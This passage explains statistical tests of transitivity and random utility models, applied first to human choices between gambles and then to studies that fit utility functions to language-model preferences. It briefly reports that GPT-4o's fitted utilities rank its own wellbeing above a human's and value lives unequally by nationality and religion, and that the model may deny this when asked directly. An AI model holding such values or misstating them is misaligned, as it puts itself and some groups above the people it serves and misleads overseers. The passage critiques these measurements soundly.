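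Birnbaum agreed that weak stochastic transitivity was a poor test but thought the triangle inequalities had a similar flaw. Both use only the frequency of each choice, and people with quite different preferences can have the same frequencies. Suppose three diners each choose many times from all three pairs of dishes, one round after another:

| How the diner chooses | Burrito over pasta | Pasta over sushi | Burrito over sushi | Rounds with a cycle |
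|---|---|---|---|---|
| draws one of the adviser's three rankings for each round | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | none |
| draws one of the three rankings again for each choice | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | one-third |
| follows a cycle in two-thirds of rounds and the reverse cycle in the rest | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | all |

All three diners pass the triangle inequalities, including the one who never has a ranking. The diner who draws a new ranking for each choice shows more cycles than someone choosing by coin toss would, even though each of her choices follows a transitive ranking. To tell the three apart, an observer has to look at which choices occur together in a round and know how long a ranking lasts.

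The test that Regenwetter and colleagues used assumes that people draw a new ranking for each choice, independently of the others. Birnbaum checked this in their data by comparing each student's answers in different rounds. If the draws were independent, rounds close together should be no more alike than rounds far apart. But for 15 of the 18 students, the answers became less alike as the gap between rounds grew. In another experiment, he and a colleague found a few people whose choices fitted one ranking perfectly for two or more rounds of 20 choices, and later fitted the reverse ranking equally well. This would be extremely unlikely if people drew a new ranking for every choice.

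Birnbaum prefers a *true and error model*, which assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed within a block of choices but may change between blocks. These preferences may or may not be transitive, and the person's answers also contain random errors. To estimate the error rate e, the experimenter asks the same question twice within a block. If the person's two answers differ 18% of the time, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.18, so e is 10%.

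Allowing for errors also prevents a random utility model from failing for trivial reasons. Suppose one gamble pays $95 or $12 on a coin toss, and another pays $84 or $10. If every ranking a person might draw puts more money above less, she should never choose the second gamble. Without an allowance for errors, the model would be refuted if she chose it a few times by mistake. With a 10% error rate, she should choose the second gamble 10% of the time.

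Using this model, Birnbaum and a colleague estimated that about 1% of participants in one experiment had truly intransitive preferences among three gambles. Of the 183 most consistent participants, 77% followed the same ranking of the five gambles, and another 9% followed the reverse ranking.

Birnbaum also noticed one student in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues who took a over b 90% of the time, b over c 85% and c over d 80%, but took d over a 80% of the time. All four choices occurred together in 12 of the 20 rounds. If the student had drawn a transitive ranking independently for each choice, this would happen in at most 31.6% of rounds on average. At that rate, the probability of 12 or more such rounds in 20 is 0.008. But with 18 students and five ways to pick four of the five gambles, one result like this is not very surprising.

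### A model that predicts the cycles

Ranyard and colleagues defended Tversky's original finding by modelling how the cycles arise. They kept weak stochastic transitivity as their main test because its meaning is clear, namely that a person's majority choices form no cycle. Their model of the gambles assumes that people weigh the advantage in prize against the advantage in chance:

log-odds of taking the larger prize = a₀ + a₁k,

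where k is the number of steps between the two gambles, from 1 for neighbours to 4 for a and e. This is a function of pairs, like the totals for Fred's lunches, and it can produce cycles for the same reason. If the log-odds change sign somewhere between one step and four, the person takes the larger prize when the gambles are close together and the better chance when they are far apart.

*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) fitted this model to Tversky's data and four replications. With the estimates for Tversky's participant 1, a₀ = 2.52 and a₁ = −0.98, the model gives an 82% chance of choosing the gamble with the larger prize when the two gambles are neighbours, and 64%, 40% and 20% when they are two, three and four steps apart. These probabilities violate both conditions. In the model, participant 1 chooses a over c and c over e 64% of the time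 each, but a over e only 20% of the time, so the left side of the triangle inequality is 1.08, above the limit of 1.

The authors also compared models with *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under another, after averaging each model over its possible parameter values. This gave stronger evidence against transitivity than the earlier tests had:

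| Test of Tversky's eight participants | Condition | Participants who fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's own test | weak stochastic transitivity | 5 |
| Iverson and Falmagne's correction | weak stochastic transitivity | 1 |
| a more accurate version, in Ranyard and colleagues' later study | weak stochastic transitivity | 3 |
| Bayes factors, in the same study | weak stochastic transitivity | 6 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues' test | triangle inequalities | 1, with another on the borderline |
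| Bayes factors, in Ranyard and colleagues' later study | triangle inequalities | 3 |

In the replications, Bayes factors gave strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for over 20% of participants, and against the triangle inequalities for about a quarter. Both shares are larger than Birnbaum's 1%.

The best evidence that the cycles are not due to chance alone is that they can be predicted. In four of the five experiments, Ranyard and colleagues could use one set of a person's choices to predict whether that person would violate weak stochastic transitivity in another set. For two-thirds of the people with such a prediction, a model with violations fitted best, and the Bayes factors strongly supported it.

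### When the verdict depends on the noise

A majority cycle can be perfectly predictable and still come from transitive rankings, as the adviser's does. For three neighbouring gambles, the model of Ranyard and colleagues predicts that Tversky's participant 4 chooses a over b 68% of the time, b over c 68% and a over c 38%. These probabilities are almost the same as the adviser's two-thirds, two-thirds and one-third. Participant 4 is intransitive if the variation comes from errors around a fixed set of preferences. But a random utility model can produce exactly the same probabilities for all ten pairs. The probabilities satisfy every triangle inequality, which is enough when there are only five gambles.

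For participant 4, the Bayes factors favour Ranyard and colleagues' model over the general random utility model by about 190 to 1, even though the probabilities don't rule out transitive rankings. Their model is favoured because it has two adjustable numbers and makes narrow predictions, whereas the general random utility model covers a wide range of probabilities and therefore gives less weight to each. A narrower random utility model might do just as well. The order of the choices might show whether participant 4 made cyclic choices within single rounds, but according to Birnbaum, Tversky's data no longer exist in a form that would allow this check.

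Neither errors around one ranking nor a mixture of rankings easily explains Participant 3's choices. But this conclusion assumes that a to e are the right labels for the gambles. Birnbaum suspects that Tversky's cycles, if they were real, came from wheels that looked identical when the chances were nearly equal. Gamble a would then seem to offer a larger prize at the same chance when shown next to b, but not next to e. If the gambles were labelled by how their wheels looked, a would count as a different option in each of these pairs, and the cycle could disappear. An experimenter could test this by printing the exact chances beside the wheels. If the cycles persisted when participants could see that 7/24 was less than 8/24, the look of the wheels would not explain them.

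## How utilities are fitted to language-model choices

A language model can answer the same question thousands of times without remembering its earlier answers, so experimenters don't have to hide repeated questions among unrelated ones, as they do with people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 language models. They concluded that the models have value systems, which become more coherent as models become more capable, and reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o was willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

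### Collecting the choices

The options are 500 short texts, each describing something that might happen. In some, "you" receive a kayak, $500,000 or a job as a fry cook at McDonald's. In others, global poverty falls by 10% or an asteroid devastates the Earth. Each prompt presents two texts, labeled A and B, as observations about the state of the world, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model must respond with only A or B.

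Mazeika and colleagues collect 20 answers for each pair, ten with one text first and ten with the other first. They leave the model's sampling temperature at 1.0, which lets its answers vary. If the model chooses the kayak 8 times when it comes first and 6 times when it comes second, they record a choice probability of 14/20, or 70%.

Asking about all 124,750 pairs would take about 2.5 million answers per model, so the researchers ask about only 8,965 pairs, or about 7%. They start with random pairs, chosen so that each text appears in two of them, and fit a first set of utilities. Then they add pairs in batches of 500 and refit after each batch. They prefer pairs whose estimated utilities are close together and whose texts have appeared in few questions so far. Close pairs are more informative because the model's choice is harder to predict. Each text ends up in about 36 pairs on average.

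### Turning frequencies into utilities

The authors use a Thurstonian model, which assumes that an option's utility varies from one choice to the next. Each option x has a normally distributed utility with its own mean μx and standard deviation σx. For each choice, the language model in effect draws a utility for both options and takes the higher one. If the draws are independent, their difference is also normally distributed, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy², so

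P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%.

For 500 options there are 500 means and 500 variances to estimate, and the authors adjust them until the predicted probabilities are close to the observed ones. The usual measure of closeness is the likelihood. If x won k of the 20 choices between x and y, that pair contributes

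k ln P(x over y) + (20 − k) ln(1 − P(x over y)),

and the best fit is the one with the largest total over all pairs.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option only a score s, with no variance:

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + e^−(sx − sy)).

The two models make nearly the same predictions when all the variances in the Thurstonian model are equal. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, and the Thurstonian model predicts 91%.

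Separate variances make a bigger difference. Suppose A, B and C have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 2, 0.1 and 0.1:

| Comparison | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | Φ(0.5/√(2² + 0.1²)) = Φ(0.25) | 0.60 |
| B over C | Φ(0.5/√(0.1² + 0.1²)) = Φ(3.54) | 0.9998 |
| A over C | Φ(1/√(2² + 0.1²)) = Φ(0.50) | 0.69 |

Strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat C at least 99.98% of the time. Bradley–Terry scores can't produce this pattern, because they would have to give A a larger lead over C than B has over C. An option like A might be a vague text that the language model reads differently each time. A has the highest mean, but B wins more often on average (70% against A's 64%). A ranking by fitted means can therefore differ from a ranking by wins.

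The example still satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity, as every Thurstonian model with independent draws must. The formula divides the gap in means by d(x, y) = √(σx² + σy²). Since d(A, C) can't exceed d(A, B) + d(B, C), the divided gap between A and C is at least as large as the smaller of the other two. The option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so a Thurstonian model rules out majority cycles. The adviser who always walks to the closer meeting place follows a transitive ranking every day, but no choice of means and variances can reproduce her choices.

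### How well the utilities fit

To test the fit, Mazeika and colleagues ask the language model about randomly chosen pairs that they didn't use for fitting. Held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs for which the fitted utilities predict the more frequent choice. They compare GPT-4o with a program that answers A or B at random:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 92.0% | 50.3% |
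| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Logarithm of the probability of a cycle | −1.61 | −0.484 |

Average confidence is the share of answers that went to the option chosen more often in each pair, averaged over pairs. It exceeds 50% even for random answers, because 20 random answers seldom split evenly between two options.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since released newer generations. The proprietary ones are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. The paper reports 18 others with downloadable weights, from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, although its appendix lists 28.

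The paper's graphs measure scale by a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Across models, this score has a correlation of 0.76 with held-out accuracy and −0.79 with the logarithm of the probability of a cycle. The paper reports that this probability falls below 1% for the largest models, but GPT-4o's value of −1.61 corresponds to about 2.5% if the logarithm is to base 10, as it is on the graph. Also in base 10, the random program's value corresponds to about 33%, although tossing a coin for each pair makes only 25% of triples cyclic. The measure may therefore not simply be the proportion of triples that are cyclic.

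An accuracy of 92% over 500 varied options rules out random answers, but choices between options of similar utility could still be disordered. Two options chosen at random from a ranking of 500 are on average 167 places apart. If the fitted ranking predicted every choice between options more than 42 places apart, and did no better than a coin toss on closer ones, it would still be 92% accurate.

Low accuracy is also hard to interpret. An agent indifferent among all 500 options still has a utility function, which gives every option the same number. If it picks at random when forced to choose, its answers look like the random program's, and the fitted utilities predict about half of them. The smaller models may therefore score poorly because they have few preferences among these texts, even if those preferences don't conflict.

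### What the frequencies determine

A Thurstonian model's predicted probabilities stay the same if every mean is shifted by the same constant, or if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same positive number. The zero point and unit of its utilities are therefore arbitrary, so a utility of 2 means nothing by itself. In Bradley–Terry, only the zero point is arbitrary, because one unit of utility always corresponds to a difference of 1 in the log-odds.

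In the first version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues described utilities as unique up to a choice of zero and unit. In the revised version, they say that preferences determine utilities only up to an increasing transformation. The revised statement is right for preferences alone, while the original holds for choice frequencies if the Thurstonian model is correct.

Unanimous answers give little information about the size of the gap between two options. If the gap is twice d(x, y), the better option wins all 20 choices 63% of the time. At three times d(x, y), it does so 97% of the time, and at four times or more, almost always. The likelihood of a unanimous result keeps rising slightly as the gap grows, so the fitted gap depends on where the fitting starts, when it stops, or any penalty on large values.

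Comparisons with other options can sometimes settle how large a utility gap is. If A beats C in all 20 choices, A beats B in 17 of 20, and B beats C in 17 of 20, then with equal variances the two smaller gaps add up to about 2.1, and we'd expect A to beat C all 20 times. Asking about close pairs therefore helps, as long as the model gives mixed answers to some of them.

Models sometimes give few mixed answers. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) applied the method to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. He started from 48 principles for using AI in teaching, developed with a panel of experts, and wrote three scenarios for each, one following the principle, one neutral and one contradicting it. He asked about each of the 10,296 pairs of these 144 scenarios ten times, five times in each order. GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times for about 74% of the pairs.

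The fitted utilities ran from 6.62, for automatically adapting materials for visually impaired learners, to −9.65, for portraying Western culture as superior. The next lowest was −6.89, for portraying social problems as unsolvable. If GPT-5.1 rejected both scenarios almost every time, we could learn little from its answers about how much worse one is than the other. The order is more reliable, since Autenrieth found only 22 cycles in 10,000 random triples.

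He also reports that the utilities predicted 92.79% of the pairs correctly, but this counts all the pairs, including those he used for fitting. Overfitting probably raised the figure only a little, because the Thurstonian model fits only 288 numbers to 10,296 pairs. It is less certain how he counted the 1,018 pairs that split exactly five–five, since neither prediction is right or wrong for those.

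The more decisive a language model is, the less we can learn from its choice frequencies about the sizes of the utility gaps. Gambles provide more information. Mazeika and colleagues added options such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, then compared each gamble's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. The mean error was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores. This is some evidence that the sizes of the gaps are meaningful, because stretching some gaps while keeping the order would usually make the error larger.

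### What the procedure treats as the same option

Fitting utilities to a model's choices requires deciding which options count as the same, just as an observer of diners has to decide whether two burritos are the same. The procedure treats each text as one option, whatever the alternative is. For example, a government shutdown counts as the same option whether the model compares it with a horse or with a fall in global poverty, even if the second comparison makes the model think more about the shutdown's victims. Such effects appear in the fit as prediction errors or a larger variance. So do differences in how the model reads a text, such as taking the "you" who becomes a fry cook to be itself in one answer and a human in another.

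The procedure also pools choices from the two presentation orders. In one example, GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, and took whichever came first. In both orders, it took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always choosing the first option when it has to choose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to choose the second option in such cases. Pooling turns both habits into a 50% choice probability. The researchers found that utilities predict held-out choices better with pooling.

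A fixed bonus for being shown first, like the one for the diner's dishes, would explain GPT-4o's answers equally well. Suppose GPT-4o gives $3,000 a utility of 3, the car 4 and $4,000 a utility of 5, and adds 1.5 to whichever option comes first. It would then choose the first option when comparing the car with either amount, but would always choose $4,000 over $3,000. Pooling would record two ties and one strict preference, which no utility function can represent. The coffee drinker's choices raised the same problem, but here pooling creates it, because the underlying utilities are consistent. Comparing pooled with unpooled answers doesn't distinguish this explanation from the authors'.

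The paper also treats wording as irrelevant. It fits separate utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the question, changing the option labels and placing the question after long software-engineering logs. The utilities remain highly correlated. This is good evidence that the broad ranking doesn't depend on wording, but a correlation over very different options can stay high even if many close pairs switch places. Lives in two similar countries could be one of those pairs.

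Finally, the model can't answer "neither", so its choices are complete by design, as are those of a person who has no view on Cork and Ayr but must pick one. The authors take rising confidence as a sign that larger models' preferences are becoming more complete. But a model that would decline to rank two groups of people, if it could, might still pick the same group every time, and its 20 identical answers would look like a strong preference. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by letting the model decline and checking whether it still picks the same group.

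### From a good fit to a value system

Mazeika and colleagues infer from their results that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". They argue mainly that meaningless answers wouldn't fit a single ranking of 500 varied options so well, and that the fit improves with scale. They contrast their conclusion with the view that models merely repeat scattered biases from their training data.

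The good fit is strong evidence that the answers aren't random, but it would also be expected under other explanations. A model that ranked the texts by how pleasant they sound, or by what it expects most people to prefer, would be just as consistent. The representation theorem doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, since it gives a utility function even to the man who fears odd numbers. Later studies have also found evidence against a single ranking.

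The same paper's political experiment shows that consistent answers need not reveal a model's own values. The researchers told a model that it was a particular politician, asked it the same kind of question and fitted utilities to the answers. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump. The fitted utilities therefore depend on the character the model is playing. A critic could say that, without such an instruction, the utilities describe the character of a helpful assistant. A defender could reply that users talk to this character, so its preferences are the ones that matter in practice.

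Two other experiments bear more directly on whether the utilities influence what models do. In one, the authors asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is better evidence of values than the fit alone, especially for functionalists, who identify preferences by how they help produce behaviour. However, a model that names a painting is still only answering a question about preferences.

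In the other experiment, they trained a simple linear predictor to recover the utilities from a model's internal activity as it processed each text. The predictor did little better than chance for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but was nearly as accurate as the directly fitted utilities for one with 70 billion. The larger model's internal activity therefore contains information about the utilities, but showing that the model uses this information to choose would require changing that activity and checking whether its choices change too.

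### Exchange rates between lives

To obtain the exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues use options that combine a quantity with a good, such as a number of lives in a particular country. They fit a curve to the utilities of different quantities N of each good X:

U(N of X) = a ln N + b,

where a and b can differ between goods. Two quantities are worth the same when their curves give the same utility. If two countries have the same a, then the number of lives in country X that equals one life in country Y is

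e^((bY − bX)/a).

With a = 0.5, for example, multiplying the number of lives by ten adds about 1.15 to the utility. If bY is 1.15 higher than bX, ten lives in X have the same utility as one life in Y.

The authors report that in GPT-4o's fitted utilities, one Japanese life equals about ten American lives, and one atheist life equals about ten Christian lives. Pakistani lives rank above Chinese lives, which rank above American lives, and GPT-4o's own wellbeing ranks above that of a middle-class American. They add that the same model may deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked directly, and they take this as a sign that the analysis reveals values that direct questions miss.

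These rates depend strongly on how much quantity affects the model's choices. If a is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the same difference of 1.15 between two countries gives a rate of 100 to 1. A model whose choices barely depend on the number of lives will therefore appear to value nationalities very unequally, even if its preference between countries is slight. Extending the curves beyond the quantities in the questions makes the problem worse. One exchange rate between individuals in the first version is 6.4 × 10²¹, although the accompanying graph covers only a tenth of a year to ten years of healthy life. The paper drops goods whose curves fit poorly, but a good fit within this range doesn't support a rate so far outside it.

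Olli Järviniemi objected in a comment on the forum LessWrong that the exchange rates may measure something other than what the authors report. GPT-4o chose between pairs of observations about the world, and the authors used a curve through its fitted utilities to calculate that it would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody asked it to compare charities or sacrifice anyone, so the rate may not predict whether it would count one Japanese life as ten American ones when comparing charities. Someone who wanted to know how it would advise a charity could ask for that advice and vary only the nationalities.

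The word "observations" may also affect the choices. News that ten people have survived is better if they would otherwise have died. If GPT-4o assumes that Americans in danger usually survive anyway, it might choose the news that people in Pakistan have survived, even if it values all lives equally. The exchange rate would then reflect its beliefs about who was at risk.

In the revised version, Mazeika and colleagues keep the claim about American and Japanese lives but move the details to an appendix. They also acknowledge a related limitation: their questions don't specify a baseline. For example, a model that believes cancer has already been cured may give little utility to the observation that it has been. They describe this as a problem for comparing different models, but say they found little distortion in practice. It could also affect a comparison between two countries within one model.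 An experimenter could check by stating in every question that the people will die unless the model chooses them. If the rate of ten to one persisted, different assumptions about who was already safe could not explain it.

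## Whether one utility function is enough for a language model

The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted predict 92% of GPT-4o's held-out choices. The other 8% could be random errors around a single ranking, or they could follow a pattern that no single ranking can produce. Later studies looked for such patterns in other language models and reached different conclusions about where the patterns come from.

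### A test for a single ranking

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven models with downloadable weights four tasks, each with 50 items. The models decided which of two American cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment that put such dilemmas to the public. Each model compared every pair of items repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

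The test measures how far the answers fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C only 65%, the shortfall from the required 80% is 15 percentage points. Chawla and colleagues average the shortfall over all 19,600 triples of items. A model with a single ranking would also show some shortfall, because a limited number of answers gives only rough frequencies. To find out how much, they fit a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the gap between their average win rates, then simulate 1,000 sets of answers from the curve.

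In nearly every combination of model and task, the real answers fell short by more than the simulated ones. This held even when the researchers compared only answers given under the same instructions and presentation order. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

The paper concludes that no single ranking can explain the answers, whatever the noise, and states that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The statement about random utility models is true only if every item has the same independent noise. A Thurstonian model with separate variances, like the one Mazeika and colleagues fit, can violate strong stochastic transitivity, and the adviser who walks to the closer meeting place violates even weak stochastic transitivity. The test therefore counts against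 Bradley–Terry scores and equal-variance Thurstonian models, but not against Thurstonian models with separate variances.

Majority cycles would also count against separate variances. In an example from Chawla and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. This is only one triple out of 19,600. A proper test would compare the number of majority cycles with the number expected by chance.

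The labels could also cause some of the excess. Each item gets a random letter so that a model's bias toward a particular letter doesn't always help the same item. But the algorithm in the paper's appendix draws the two letters once per pair and keeps them for every question about that pair. If a model tends to pick B over Q whatever the letters stand for, the item labelled B has an advantage in both presentation orders and under all four versions of the instructions. Other pairs have other letters, so a single ranking couldn't fit the results. Drawing new letters for every question would remove this problem.

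### A mixture of rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model has several rankings and follows one of them each time it answers. Their mixture model has up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores. For each answer, the language model draws set k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a coin with probability αₖ and otherwise follows the scores in that set:

P(x over y) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)/(1 + e^−(sₓₖ − sᵧₖ))].

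The effective number of rankings summarizes the weights πₖ. It is 3 when three rankings are equally common and lower when some are rarer. People's answers to the Moral Machine, for example, split into three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective number of about 2.6. The most common ranking prioritizes children and pregnant women, and the next prioritizes law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. One ranking is enough to describe the answers of Google's Gemma 4 31B on this task, and it resembles the most common human one. Describing the answers of the older Gemma 3 12B takes about two, and neither resembles the main human rankings.

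To check whether the extra rankings improve predictions, the researchers split the pairs into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. The mixture did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. Random letters probably don't explain these gains, because the mixture model isn't given the letters assigned to the held-out pairs.

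The gains were small or absent for jokes and cities, although OLMo's effective number of rankings was 3.5 for jokes and 4.9 for cities. Finding several rankings in a fit therefore doesn't show that a language model uses them. For OLMo's answers about half-lives, the fitted mixture model has only one ranking, but the excess shortfall is 7.7 percentage points, among the five largest in the study. A single set of Bradley–Terry scores with coin tosses always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so something else must explain that excess.

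Different rankings also don't necessarily reflect different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B follows two rankings in 41% of its answers about cities, and both put Denver third out of 50. Its most common ranking puts Denver 41st. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, so this looks like confusion about Denver.

### Five models and sixty sets of choices

Wasson and colleagues tested five other models on moral judgments, using sentences that psychologists had written to illustrate violations of seven principles. The six blocks of seven sentences run from the most to the least severe, and each block has one violation of each principle. In one block, a woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel, which violates physical care, and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team, which violates loyalty. For each of the 21 pairs in a block, the model had to choose the morally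 worse act. The researchers ran each block in two presentation orders, which gives 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

The researchers didn't need to repeat any questions, because a language model assigns a probability to every word or symbol that could come next. The prompt asked for only "1" or "2", and they read off the probabilities of those two answers. They turned off reasoning, so the probabilities describe the model's immediate response.

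A set passes the weakest test if its majority choices form no cycle. It passes the strictest test if the model follows one ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. It passes the random utility test if some mixture of rankings could produce the choice probabilities.

| Model | Majority choices form a ranking | Follows the ranking at least 90% of the time | Passes the random utility test |
|---|---|---|---|
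| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Although 24 of the 60 sets contain majority cycles, the choices are far from random. The majority choices among the seven options form a ranking in 60% of the sets, compared with 0.24% for random choices. In 15 of the 24 sets with cycles, the paper lists only one cyclic triple out of 35, and reversing one majority choice would remove it. In 51 of the 60 sets, therefore, a single ranking for each set fits at least 20 of the 21 majority choices. The worst set, from Llama 4, has five cyclic triples, while coin tosses would average almost nine.

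However, the rankings often depend on which sentence comes first. Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. With one order, Grok ranked running over the squirrel as the worst act in its block and the bake sale as the least bad. With the other, it ranked cancelling a blind date after seeing the woman as the worst, the bake sale third and running over the squirrel sixth.

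A model that ignores the sentences could produce an even cleaner reversal. Suppose an experimenter keeps the seven sentences in a list and always shows the one nearer the top first. A model that always answers "1" then ranks the sentences transitively, in the order of the list. If the experimenter swaps the order within every pair, the ranking reverses. Passing a transitivity test in one presentation order is therefore weak evidence that a model ranks acts by how wrong they are.

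### How averaging can produce a ranking

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the majority test and the random utility test. All four ranked violations of physical care worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people had in an earlier experiment. Gemini passed the random utility test after averaging, although none of its 12 sets had passed on its own. The researchers call this an *aggregation artefact*.

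If two sets of probabilities pass the random utility test, their average also passes, because each set comes from a mixture of rankings and the average comes from the two mixtures combined. But averaging can also make failing sets pass. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 90% of the time each in one presentation order, and 10% of the time in the other. The triangle inequalities require the three probabilities to add up to between 1 and 2. They add up to 2.7 in one order and 0.3 in the other, so both sets fail. After averaging, every probability is 50% and the total is 1.5, which passes.

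The majority test is less predictable, because averaging can also create cycles. After averaging, Llama 4 had 11 cyclic triples, more than in any of its separate sets.

Averaging over the six blocks also changes what counts as an option, because setting traps for stray cats and hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler become the same option, a violation of physical care. A model could rank the sentences consistently in every block without having any general ranking of the principles.

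Wasson and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of the rankings from the separate sets. This is true of DeepSeek and Grok, but in their table GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches its ranking for both presentation orders of the fourth block.

### Can a mixture explain the cycles?

The random utility results are a problem for the idea that language models switch between Bradley–Terry rankings. A Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to adding random noise to each option's score and ranking the options by their totals, so it is a random utility model. Tossing a coin between two options gives the same probabilities as ranking all the options at random. A mixture of such models is also a distribution over rankings. So the 47 sets that fail the random utility test can't come from the kind of mixture Chawla and colleagues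 propose, however many rankings it includes.

A mixture of rankings would be most useful for the 24 sets with majority cycles. Such a mixture can produce these cycles, as the adviser's choices show, but all 24 sets fail the random utility test. The 13 sets that pass already have a majority ranking.

Both studies can still be right about their own data. Chawla and colleagues show that a mixture often predicts better than a single ranking, but they don't test whether the mixture fits the choices fully, and it could predict better and still be wrong. The two studies also used different models and questions. Neither study investigates why the results differ, so the following explanations are only possibilities.

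Pooling could make the mixture look better than it is. Chawla and colleagues fit their mixture to answers from all four versions of the instructions and both presentation orders. If a model follows a different ranking for each version, pooling the answers produces the kind of mixture they found. A model might rank jokes differently across versions, for instance, because two of the four tell it that it is a professional comedian. Pooling can't explain why a single ranking fails, since the failures persist within each version and order. Fitting the mixture to one version and one order at a time would show how much of its improvement over a single ranking remains.

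The difference could also come from using exact probabilities instead of sampled answers. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C and chooses A over B 99.9% of the time, B over C 99.9% of the time and A over C 99% of the time. The left side of the triangle inequality is 0.999 + 0.999 − 0.99 = 1.008, just above the limit of 1. This set fails the random utility test, although a few dozen sampled answers would almost never reveal the violation. One of Llama 4's sets fails even though it follows a single ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair, so no triangle inequality in that set can exceed its limit by more than 0.1. Wasson and colleagues don't report how large the failures are, and their paper has an unfilled placeholder where the numerical tolerance should be.

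Reasoning may matter as well. Several of the models in the study by Chawla and colleagues reason before answering, and they could settle on a different consideration each time, much like drawing a ranking. This can't happen when the choice is measured by first-token probability. But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 14B answers directly and its fit for the Moral Machine still has 2.8 effective rankings.

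Each of a model's choices could follow one of several transitive rankings even if the choice probabilities fail the random utility test, because the test assumes that each ranking's chance of being used is the same for every pair. A choice that involves a pregnant woman might lead the model to rank people by vulnerability, while a choice between a doctor and a criminal might lead it to rank them by status. But if the pair can determine the ranking, this explanation fits any set of choices, just as labelling each option with its menu does.

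It would become testable with independent evidence of which ranking the model is using. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for this evidence in the models' written reasoning or internal activity. An experimenter could also ask about all pairs in a single prompt and check whether the answers within each reply form a cycle, as Birnbaum did with rounds of human choices.

### Gambles and portfolios

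Language models look more consistent when the options differ only in a few numbers. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 the kind of gambles that Tversky used. They used five sets of five gambles and wrote the prizes and chances in six formats. They asked about each pair ten times in each presentation order, for 60,000 answers in all.

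They then computed 600 Bayes factors. Half compared weak stochastic transitivity with a model that allows any choice probabilities, and half compared a mixture of rankings with that same model. Only 11 of the 600 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture. All 11 came from models that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the chances were written as percentages and the prizes with dollar signs. In most cases, the mixture was the best of the three models.

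This is weaker support for a mixture of rankings than it appears, because Song and colleagues pooled the two presentation orders. If a Llama model always picks the first gamble, pooling gives each gamble in a pair 10 wins out of 20. With a uniform prior, the Bayes factor for a condition is the share of the posterior probability that satisfies it, divided by the share of all possible choice probabilities that satisfy it. Song and colleagues put the second share at 5% for the mixture and 12% for weak stochastic transitivity.

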